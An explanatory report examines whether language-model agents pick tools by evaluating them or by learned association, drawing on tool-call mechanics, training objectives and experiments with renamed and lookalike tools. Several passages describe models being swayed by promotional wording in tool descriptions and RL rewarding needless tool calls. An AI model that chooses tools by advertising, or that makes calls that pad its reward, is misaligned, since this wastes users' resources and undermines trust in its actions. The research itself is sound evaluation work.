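# Does tool selection by language-model agents reflect decision-making or learned pattern matching?

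## What a tool call is and what would make it a choice

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. By itself it can only produce text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are software such as a web search, a calculator or an email program, and define a text format for requesting them. A tool call is a request in that format that names a tool and gives its arguments (the values the tool needs to run). Outside software then executes the request. A language-model agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools and takes in the results until it gives a final answer.

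Whether picking a tool amounts to making a decision is disputed. The model may work out what the available tools would do for the task, or it may reproduce learned pairings between certain requests and certain calls. Both accounts fit most of an agent's ordinary behavior, so telling them apart requires being clear about what happens in a tool call and what "choice" should mean.

### One request through the loop

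Suppose a user types "email Kevin that the delivery comes on Thursday". *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) uses a fuller version of this request, with an address and a subject line, and a matching tool. The tool has a name (`send_email`), a description ("Send a new email.") and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs it accepts (`to`, `subject` and `body`). These and the tool's position in the list of available tools make up the tool metadata, which is all the information the model receives about the tool.

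The model doesn't see the code behind the tool. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for programmers, includes a sample temperature function that returns 22 for any city. In the example, the model requests the temperature in Paris, gets "22" back and reports 22°C to the user.

Tool metadata has to be converted to text before the model can use it. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an interface that builds a special system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) from the tool definitions. OpenAI's *Function calling* adds that the definitions are inserted in a syntax the model has been trained on. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such prompt in full, for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. It opens with a statement that the model may call functions, then lists one file-writing tool and gives a template for writing a call.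 This fixed part of the prompt, consisting of role instructions, tool schemas and the template, is called the scaffold, and the user's request follows it.

Software then cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's output is a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The system samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes generation as just this repetition. A tool call is a string of tokens like any other, so its probability is a product. If c is the prompt and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the call, then

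P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

In many models, a tool call begins with a special token, x₁, whereas an ordinary reply begins with a word. Gong and colleagues measured this token's probability in Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, on coding tasks where the file-writing tool was available. It averaged 0.85 when the request began with a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 when it began with an analysis verb such as "discuss".

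Suppose the model generates the opening token for the message to Kevin. The next tokens spell out `send_email`, his address, a subject and a sentence about Thursday. No email exists yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An application reads the text of the call, runs the email program and appends the result, perhaps just "sent", to the conversation as more text. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and produces either another call or a reply to the user.

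Many applications handle this traffic through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications with external systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026). By July 2026, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

### Whether to call, which tool, and with what arguments

People often use "tool selection" to mean three different things: whether to call a tool at all, which tool to call, and what arguments to give it. A model can get two of these right and still fail, for example by calling the right messaging tool with the wrong recipient.

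Developer settings can fix some parts of a tool call and leave others to the model. OpenAI's default leaves it to the model whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what arguments to pass. A developer who sets the tool choice to "required" removes the option of not calling, and one who forces a particular function leaves only the arguments open. Anthropic explained in its 2025 documentation that its interface forces a call by writing the beginning of the model's message, so the model starts out already inside a call. A forced call is therefore no evidence of whether the model would have called a tool otherwise. A well-formed call is also little evidence of choice, since OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments conform to the schema.

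Experiments divide along the same lines. Gong and colleagues studied whether a model calls a tool, but did not assess whether it picked a suitable one or wrote valid arguments. Li and colleagues studied which tool a model picks, without executing any calls.

The order in which a model writes the parts of a tool call is a poor guide to the order in which they are settled. In Hugging Face's example, Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, had one tool for temperature and one for wind speed, and it wrote the arguments before the tool's name. The arguments included a unit, celsius, which only the temperature tool accepts, so the wind-speed tool was ruled out before the model named either one.

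### Association and evaluation

In this report, a learned association is a selection driven by features that accompanied a tool in training, whether or not the tool helps with the current task. An evaluated choice is a selection that depends on the effects each option would have on the task, and changes when those effects change. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) provides the basis for the second definition by requiring correct selection to be sensitive to what a tool does, not just to what its name suggests.

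Training can produce both evaluated choices and learned associations, whether the model copies example transcripts or is rewarded for its own attempts, so the definitions don't depend on where the behaviour came from. They also don't involve consciousness, belief or desire, which philosophical theories of agency disagree about. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two either, because a model can evaluate its options and still choose badly if it is wrong about what a tool would do, while a learned association can be right nearly all the time.

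Because of that last possibility, we can't tell from the email to Kevin whether the model chose the tool. Requests to email someone probably appeared in training alongside calls to an email tool. A model that learned only this pairing will call `send_email`, and so will a model that compares the available tools. We couldn't distinguish the two even with a thousand more requests of the same kind.

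Familiarity makes a difference in practice. Anthropic recommends its own published schemas for jobs such as running shell commands and editing files, because it trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with exactly those schemas. The company says Claude calls them more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing. Learned association predicts this sort of gap, although "reliably" may refer to the arguments as much as to the choice of tool.

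### Two tests

To separate the accounts, an experimenter needs a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature of the prompt or the tool, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the selection changes. The basic versions change either a tool's wording or its function while keeping the other the same.

| What changes | Example | Learned association predicts | Evaluated choice predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
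| Nothing | "Email Kevin" with `send_email` available | The correct call | The correct call |
| Wording only | The same tool under an unfamiliar name | Selection moves away from the tool | Selection stays, if the text still makes the function clear |
| Function only | The same name, but the tool now only saves drafts | Selection stays with the tool | Selection moves to a tool that sends |

Real experiments are less clear-cut than the table. Li and colleagues offered five models, with reasoning off or at its minimum, pairs of email tools that differed only in the name of one parameter. When one tool used `receiver` instead of `to`, the models picked it in 35% to 51% of trials, not far from an even split. When it used `recipient_id`, they picked it in only 1% to 10%.

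The models seemed to prefer a familiar word, but the new name also suggested that the tool needed a different input, since an ID is usually a database code, not an email address. When the experimenters gave both versions of the field the same description, the models picked the tool with `to` in only 50% to 60% of trials. A clean test has to reword a tool without giving a careful reader any reason to think it works differently.

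A model's choice between equally good tools also reveals little about whether it evaluates them. In Li and colleagues' comparisons of two order-placing tools that differed only in their names, all five models picked whichever tool came first in 92% to 100% of trials. This is hardly deliberation, but the models had nothing to deliberate about, and taking the first tool is as sensible as tossing a coin. Position and wording are evidence against evaluation when they lead a model to pick a tool that serves the task worse.

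Changing what a tool does without changing its metadata cannot affect a model's first call, whether it is deciding or matching patterns, because the model sees only the metadata. It could not tell in advance, for example, that a temperature function always returns 22. Experimenters therefore have to keep the name and most of the text and change one informative detail. Li and colleagues gave two tools the same name and description, but gave one an extra optional field, `cc`, for copying in another person. When requests did not mention a copy, the models picked the tool with the extra field about half the time, mostly depending on which tool was listed first. When the request asked for a copy, all five models picked the tool with the field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

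This is what evaluated choice predicts, but simple word matching might have been enough to produce it, because the request said "CC" and the schema said `cc`. In a further variation, the tool that could send copies had a field named `recipient_id`. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus still picked that tool every time, but GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise called the tool that could not send copies. Li and colleagues attribute this to the misleading name, but a model that interpreted the field as requiring an ID arguably had some reason to avoid the tool.

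Anand and Chattaraj tested a broader set of changes. They added lookalike tools, each differing from a real tool in one respect, and ran eight models at their providers' default settings. The share of calls that went to lookalikes, averaged over tasks, ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B.

How often the models called a lookalike depended heavily on how it had been altered. Some lookalikes required an argument the agent could not supply. The six commercially hosted models called one of these in under 1% of the tasks that included it, against 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29% for Qwen3-8B. Other lookalikes differed mainly in their promotional descriptions, such as "research-grade", and the hosted models called those in 22% of tasks. GPT-4.1, for example, called an "advanced" converter to turn five miles into kilometres. So the same models can respond to a real defect in a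 tool and still be swayed by advertising, which a test using only one kind of lookalike would have missed.

### What "it only predicts tokens" leaves open

A language model's output is a next-token prediction, but that description leaves open what computation produces the prediction. Some people nevertheless conclude from it that a model cannot choose anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this inference the "Redescription Fallacy" and compares it to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings. To support their conclusion, they would also need to show that a system of this kind cannot carry out the process that choosing requires.

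Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object that describing models as next-token predictors also explains too little. If one model answers baseball questions well and another gives good baking advice, token prediction can't explain the difference, because both models do it. The output format therefore can't settle whether models evaluate their tools.

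A model that predicts one token at a time can base that prediction on a word it has not yet written, which the output format does not reveal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied this in a much smaller problem. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got these right, while the two smallest always put "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model's activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output, Hanna and Ameisen found components that represented "accountant" before the model had written either word. Switching these components off made "an" less likely.

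Research on tool calls often uses two methods to study a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether a call is about to follow. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Hanna and Ameisen warn that the model may not use it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Gong and colleagues added one vector at a single layer of Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, and the model responded to every held-out request for analysis with a tool call instead of a text reply.

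The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. People can read it directly, unlike activations, but it may not accurately describe the computation that produced the call. Li and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both switched it off or kept it to a minimum, so their results cover tool selection with little or no written reasoning beforehand.

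## How training on text prediction produces tool calls

Developers train a language model in stages. In each stage, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make certain tokens more likely. The tokens come from existing text in pretraining, from example transcripts in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and from the model's own attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning (RL). Tool calls are also made of tokens, so each stage can make them more or less likely.

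### Pretraining and mid-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens that includes code, web pages and long documents. A good deal of such text concerns the use of software. Function calls in programs look much like tool calls, with a name followed by arguments in brackets. API documentation, which explains how one program can request a service from another, lists names, inputs and effects. Command-line logs show commands followed by their output.

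From logs alone, a model could learn that requests to compress a folder go with a certain command. Documentation describes what each option of that command does, including options that hardly anyone uses, so a model trained on it also has the information to work out which option a new task needs, though it may not use it that way.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text but on a mixture chosen to build particular skills. The AI developer Reflection describes this stage in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. For its mid-training, Reflection collected thousands of documentation pages on command-line tools and Python libraries, along with manual pages and forum threads with accepted answers. It also generated complete terminal tasks,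 each with a reference solution and a hidden test. *MidTool* (2026) applies the same idea to two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, mid-training them on tool-use data before any SFT or RL.

### Toolformer

A model that has only been pretrained can already write plausible tool calls if its prompt contains a few examples. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this ability. The researchers started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. For each tool, they showed GPT-J a few examples and had it propose calls at various points in ordinary web text. They ran every proposed call and kept only those whose results made the text that followed easier to predict.

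To measure this, they used the model's prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next tokens a low probability. For a call at position i in a text x₁ … xₙ, with z standing for whatever they placed in front of the text, the loss is

L(z) = − Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i onwards.

The weights w add up to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help almost immediately. Schick and colleagues then compared two quantities:

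L⁺ = L(call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its result)

They kept the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that they set separately for each tool.

Toolformer includes the example sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose GPT-J generates two candidate calls just before "29%", one to the calculator and one to the calendar. The loss values below are invented.

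| Placed in front of the text | Calculator: 400 / 1400 → 0.29 | Calendar: → today's date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| The call without its result | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| The call with its result | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| L⁻ − L⁺ | 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1 | 3.2 − 3.1 = 0.1 |

With a threshold of 1.0, the filter keeps the calculator call and discards the calendar call. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to an average probability of about 5% for the tokens that follow, and a loss of 0.9 to about 41%. The filter includes a comparison with a call that lacks its result because the text of a call can itself be a hint. Here "400 / 1400" already suggests that a ratio is coming, so the filter should measure only what the calculator's answer adds.

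In the last step, Schick and colleagues inserted the surviving calls into the original texts and fine-tuned GPT-J on the result with the ordinary next-token loss. This step doesn't compare calling with not calling. GPT-J just learns to predict a calculator call after text such as "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or". The researchers tested whether calls were useful earlier, when they filtered the data. The trained model can't run that filter as it writes, because the filter needs the text after the call, which doesn't exist yet. So the model has to predict from the preceding words alone where a call would be useful.

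The filter also measures usefulness imperfectly. In a web page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search that returned an irrelevant article on a 1970s rock single lowered the loss by 0.92. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", which the researchers judged useful, lowered it by only 0.33. The data GPT-J learned from also associated calculator calls with numbers, because the researchers saved computation by considering these calls only in texts with at least three numbers.

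Schick and colleagues write that the model can "decide for itself" when and how to use tools, and one of their results gives this some support. They tested it on T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact. When a call started only if its opening token was the single most likely next token, the model called a tool in 40.3% of cases. It scored 44.3 on the statements it completed without a call, compared with an average of 34.9 over the whole set when calls were disabled. It was therefore skipping calls on questions it could answer relatively well, though an association between obscure-looking names and calls might have had the same effect. For their main results, the researchers started a call whenever the opening token was among the ten most likely. This raised the share of calls to 98.1% and removed the selectivity, so most of those calls resulted more from the researchers' rule than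 from the model's own predictions.

### Supervised fine-tuning on transcripts

Developers now usually teach tool calls with transcripts of whole tasks, in which an assistant reads a request, calls tools, gets results and answers. SFT trains the model to reproduce the assistant's part. If z₁ to zₙ are the tokens of a transcript, the loss is

L = − Σ mⱼ · log p(zⱼ | z₁ … zⱼ₋₁),

where mⱼ is 1 for tokens that the assistant wrote and 0 for everything else. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses this loss on 30,395 demonstrations. In the email to Kevin, the values would be as follows.

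| Part of the transcript | m |
|---|---|
| Role instructions and tool schemas | 0 |
| "email Kevin that the delivery comes on Thursday" | 0 |
| The assistant's reasoning, if there is any | 1 |
| The call to `send_email` with its arguments | 1 |
| The result, "sent" | 0 |
| The reply to the user | 1 |

The tool's result gets a zero in the loss mask because software produced it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a model trained to predict tool results learns to make them up. *TriPhysBench* (2026) explains that masked tokens stay in the context and still influence the prediction of later tokens, so a tool's description can shape the call even though the model is not trained to reproduce it.

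Whether the model calls a tool still depends on whether it produces the token that opens a call or the one that opens a reply, and training makes whichever one the transcript contains more likely. The loss weights this token no more than a comma in the email. Call formats vary between developers. DeepSeek-V4 writes its calls in an XML-like notation built around a dedicated token, which its developers found reduced errors. They also trained a separate shortcut for chatbots. Software adds a special token after the user's message, and the model's next output indicates whether the message needs a web search.

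The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that appears in the transcript. If that token is `send_email`, treating the name as one token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to another email tool that would have worked just as well or to a weather tool. It also doesn't depend on whether the call in the transcript was a good idea.

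Developers therefore try to ensure that the demonstrations are good by testing for usefulness when they select the data, as in Toolformer. Reflection required the calls in Beam's tool-use transcripts to have arguments that fit the schema, and it used grading software to reject transcripts with useless or repeated calls. It kept transcripts of Beam's own attempts at RL tasks only if they had earned the full reward. Some transcripts from public collections contained calls but no reasoning, so Reflection added the reasoning afterwards and checked that it was consistent with the action. From these examples, the model learned to write a justification before the call, even though the call had been written first.

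Sometimes the request in a training example is written after the tool calls. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions about places, phone numbers and ticket prices, with 12 tools. They generated each chain of tool calls, then had a language model write a question that the chain would answer. One question asks for the location of the place with a certain phone number. No tool returns a location when given a phone number, so the assistant looks up the place's name and then uses the name to find the coordinates. A model can learn to produce this sequence by working out what each tool returns, or by learning that questions with a phone number and the word "location" go with these two calls in this order.

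*FinTrace* (2026), a study of tool calling in financial tasks, adds a training stage after SFT because, it argues, SFT alone does not teach a model to tell effective transcripts from ineffective ones. This stage trains Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on pairs of transcripts, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred transcript more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs give the model some information about bad calls that imitating good ones does not provide.

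### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

RL requires a way to score results, and no one has to write the correct transcript. The model attempts a task, really calling the tools, and the developer makes its more successful attempts more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4 and Reflection adapted for Beam. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets an advantage

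Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is its reward. Training then raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, lowers it in those with a negative one, and limits how far any single step can go.

In a hypothetical group of four attempts at an arithmetic problem, three are correct and earn a reward of 1, and one is wrong and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

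| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the calculator | Correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Searches the web to no purpose, then calls the calculator | Correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Works it out in text | Correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| Works it out in text and makes a slip | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

The two attempts that begin with a call have a combined advantage of about +1.15, and the other two have a combined advantage of about −1.15. The update therefore makes the model more likely to begin with a call when it gets a similar problem. It also makes the pointless search more likely, because this form of GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Over thousands of groups, such accidents largely average out. Overall, calls that raise the chance of success become more likely, calls that lower it become less likely, and calls that do neither don't consistently shift in either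 direction.

Unlike SFT, RL thus connects tool selection to its consequences. If a calculator started returning wrong answers, attempts that relied on it would fail and training would make those calls rarer. But this correction happens over many attempts during training, and the result may still be a habit. An animal that learns to press a lever for food has also been shaped by consequences, and it may keep pressing for a while after the food stops.

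Rewards are rarely as simple as in the example. Lv and colleagues weighted correctness at 0.8 and correct formatting at 0.2. For its general tool-use tasks, Reflection gave a score of 1 only if an attempt met every criterion, with no partial credit. These tasks covered 1,107 tools, with an average of 62 available per task. In about half of the tasks, chosen at random, Beam started without the full list of schemas. It instead had three general-purpose tools for listing the available tools, returning a tool's full description and making the call. With so many tools and two ways of presenting them, memorised pairs of requests and tool names become less reliable, and reading descriptions becomes more useful.

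Other parts of the preparation have the opposite effect. If every attempt in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers remove tasks that are too easy. Reflection also removed web-search questions that a model could answer without searching, to exclude memorised answers. That is sensible if the aim is to train searching, but within this set, the rules "search when the answer requires it" and "search whenever the question looks like this" lead to the same behaviour.

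Beam's results are weak evidence that RL teaches more than specific pairings of requests with tool calls. Between 27% and 83% of the way through the main RL run, its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 at a high reasoning setting. The run had included no search or browsing tasks up to then, so it can't have taught Beam to pair particular requests with search calls. But the gain may have had little to do with tool selection, since a model that reasons better or persists longer will also do better on BrowseComp.

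Beam and DeepSeek-V4 both finished training with on-policy distillation rather than RL. Their developers first trained several specialist models, more than ten in DeepSeek's case, and then merged them into a single student model. The student writes its own attempts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the specialists would have assigned. The released model therefore learned its final habits by imitation, even where a specialist originally learned them from success and failure.

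### What the objectives leave out

| Training stage | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | Predicting the next token of a text | Whether a call in the text was worth making |
| SFT | Reproducing the demonstrated call | Whether another call, or none, would have served as well |
| RL with an outcome reward | Attempts that end in success | Whether each call contributed to the success, and what it cost |
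| On-policy distillation | Matching a teacher's token probabilities | Why the teacher preferred that call |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, express the gap in outcome-based RL as an equation. For a request x and a set of tools T, the probability of earning the reward is

P(success | x) = Σ P(model picks T | x) · P(success | x, T), summed over the tools.

Training increases the model's total probability of success. When two tools lead to success equally often, shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change that total, so training doesn't discourage a search whose result the model then ignores. Yang and colleagues found that irrelevant cues in the prompt can come to influence the choice of tool in such cases, at least under some conditions.

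The equation has no term for the cost of a call either. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, worked out what follows from that. They treat each request as a choice between answering from memory and calling a tool, and give each option a utility:

U = R · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ · C.

R is the reward for a correct answer, C is the cost of the option in time, tokens or calls, and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. Taking the expected value of both options and rearranging, they find that the best policy calls the tool exactly when

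P(correct | tool) − P(correct | memory) > (λ / R) · (C with the tool − C from memory).

The left side is the gain in reliability from a call, and the right side is the penalty for making it. If the reward covers only the final answer, λ is zero, so the right side is zero and any gain justifies a call. Suppose a model would answer 95.0% of a certain type of question correctly from memory and 95.1% with a search. With no penalty, the best policy is to search every time, which takes a thousand searches for each additional correct answer. If R is 1 and the penalty for a call is 0.05, the gain has to exceed five percentage points, so the best policy is to answer from memory.

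Searches that look like overuse to the person paying for them are therefore optimal under the reward. Zeng and colleagues apply this derivation to both RL and SFT, but it fits RL better. An SFT loss has no term for correctness, so a model trained on transcripts that use tools sparingly will learn to use them sparingly, even without a penalty on calls. The derivation also doesn't cover cases where a tool makes the answer worse, because the gain is then negative and a call is a mistake even with no penalty. Zeng and colleagues attribute some overuse to a second cause, which is that models underestimate how much they can answer without tools.

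Developers can penalise tool calls during training. Zeng and colleagues did so directly, and their models then made far fewer calls. When Reflection trained Beam's agentic specialist, it penalised length, so the shorter of two equally correct attempts earned a higher reward. This discourages needless calls to the extent that they add length, but the penalty is no larger for a short call to an expensive service than for a short call to a calculator.

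Decision-making and pattern matching are also harder to tell apart when training doesn't penalise tool calls. One model might estimate how much a search would help, while another searches whenever a question asks for a fact. If searching nearly always helps a little and carries no penalty, the first model will nearly always search too, so both earn the same reward and training doesn't push the second to become like the first. A penalty for each call would separate them on questions they could answer from memory, provided that the training set still contained such questions.

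The same holds for the other objectives. A loss or reward depends only on what the model writes on the training tasks, so two models that write the same things get the same score, however they arrive at them. With more varied tools and tasks, fewer habits can score as well as evaluating the options, but even with 1,107 tools a model might succeed by matching words in the request to words in the tool descriptions. We therefore can't tell from the training objective whether a trained model uses learned association or evaluated choice.

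## Three views of what a model does when it picks a tool

Two models can reach the same training score in different ways, so people who interpret tool calls need more than the score, and they usually rely on a general view of what prediction and decision are. Some hold that a model picks a tool by retrieving whatever followed similar text in training. Others call the pick a decision if the model compares its options and acts on the comparison. People who take a compatibility view hold that both descriptions can be true of the same call, or that calls can lie anywhere between the two.

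### Selection as learned association

The association view starts from what developers trained a model to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, call this the teleological approach. They take it from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand a mind through the problems it developed to solve. In their example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this. A language model has spent most of its training predicting the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expect the frequencies in that text to affect everything it does, including tasks where frequency should be irrelevant.

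They tested this on tasks with only one right answer. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it wrongly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely sentence, decoding 51% of those messages, compared with 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words.

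Probability theory explains why a good predictor would behave like this. For a request x and a tool t,

P(t | x) ∝ P(x | t) · P(t),

where P(t) is how often training transcripts contained a call to the tool, and P(x | t) is how typical the request is of those calls. Suppose a request fits a specialised tool five times better than it fits web search, but the transcripts contained 20 times as many web searches. The odds are then four to one in favour of web search. That is the best prediction of what a training transcript would contain, but it will often be wrong for a user whose tasks have a different mix.

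Research on shortcut learning supports the same expectation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails under harder conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. A model that searches the web whenever a question contains the word "latest" would also be using a shortcut.

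On the association view, a model can link calls to general features of a request, such as being a question about a recent event, without memorising whole requests. Holders of this view therefore don't count correct calls on new requests as strong evidence against it. But if the features are general enough to include what each tool would do for the present task, the association view no longer differs from the view that the model is making a decision.

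The 2023 figures are out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same researchers, McCoy, Yao and colleagues, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by RL to write a chain of thought. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, almost as well as from the first letters, although the second-letter version is much rarer. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks got harder, for instance when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". So it may take harder tasks to reveal the effect in newer models.

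*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at high reasoning effort in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model acts by writing commands. The researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx", kept the record of earlier actions and allowed the model to ask a question instead of acting. When the record suggested a definite next step, such as opening a closed container after carrying an object to it, the model acted in 99.7% of its responses. When the record suggested no definite next step, it acted in 28.9%. The model had no stated goal to evaluate its actions against, so the context must have suggested them. However, a person with a garbled note and a half-finished job might also take the obvious next step, and opening a container does little harm.

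If the association view is right, a model should prefer familiar wording and tools that were common in training, even when another tool would work better. It should be bad at selecting tools invented after training ended, unless they resemble older ones.

### Selection as a decision

Defenders of the decision view can accept this history because they think it doesn't settle what the trained model does. Natural selection favored ancestors who reproduced, but that doesn't mean people never decide anything. The defenders' argument draws on functionalism, the position in philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by its role and not by its material or origin. If some state of a model ranks the available tools by their fit to the task and that ranking causes the call, the state plays the role of a decision.

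Functionalism doesn't guarantee that a model counts as making decisions, because a functionalist may well find that nothing in the model plays the role of a decision. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues adopted an explicitly functionalist notion of ability, tested eight language models on planning and concluded that the models could not plan reliably.

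Choosing between unlike options requires some common scale. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a study of whether language models have anything that works like pleasant or unpleasant feeling, discusses value as a "common currency" in which a system compares very different outcomes before acting. A model choosing between a calculator and a web search would need something similar, such as an estimate of how much each would help. If the model works by association instead, it needs no such scale, because each kind of request can trigger its own tool call.

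*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses rational choice theory to compare the tool calls a model should make, given need, benefit and cost, with the calls it makes. This comparison gives a clear meaning to the claim that a model chose badly. It doesn't show that the model was choosing, since one could also score a thermostat against an ideal heating policy. Supporting the decision view therefore requires evidence about how the model arrives at its calls.

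Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence of this sort from outside tool use. They gave 11 open-weight models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relationships that these implied. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, which can't be explained by how often particular names appeared together in training.

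To find out how the models stored the relationships, Qin and colleagues recorded the activations for a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then copied the activations at "Eve" over those at "Beth" in the first family. If a model stored a person's relatives as labels attached to the name, it should still have treated Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, Gemma-3-27B treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, as Beth had been. It had represented the place in the family separately from the name that filled it. The other models that could do the task gave similar results.

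A model that handled tools this way could attach an unfamiliar tool name to a role it had worked out from the description. It would need that ability to evaluate tools, but it would also have to compare them, and working out who is whose grandmother involves no comparison of value.

The decision view predicts that a model selects tools by their function even when the wording changes, and that it adapts on its first call to an unfamiliar tool. It also predicts that some internal quantity tracks how well each tool fits the task, and that changing this quantity changes the call. Mistakes alone don't refute this view. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent pursuing a goal may still fail consistently because it lacks an ability, and combines behavioural tests with probes for this reason.

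### Two descriptions of one process

According to the compatibility view, tool selection can be both decision-making and learned pattern matching. The view has two versions, one based on levels of description and the other on a scale.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the same system can be described at different levels. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Shapes seem to move across the grid and absorb one another, and someone who tracks them can predict a good deal without calculating each cell. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of these shapes. The easiest way to predict its moves would be to assume that it is trying to win, even though every cell would still follow the same rule. Dennett considers a pattern real if it allows a more compact description of the data than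 a list of every data point, and he accepts that a useful description can include some errors.

We can apply this criterion to a hypothetical log of 10,000 tool calls by an agent with ten tools. The figures below are invented, and the lengths exclude the few words needed to state each rule.

| Description of the log | Calls it gets right | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every call | 100% | 33,200 |
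| "It calls the tool that best serves the task", plus a list of exceptions | 95% | 4,400 |
| "It calls the tool whose name shares a word with the request", plus a list of exceptions | 90% | 7,900 |

Both rules shorten the log a great deal, so both patterns are real, and Dennett allows that two observers may reasonably prefer different patterns in the same data. But the two rules usually pick the same tool on ordinary requests. If the log contained many requests on which they disagree, one rule would shorten it more than the other. So even someone who accepts Dennett's argument needs experiments to know which description is worth using.

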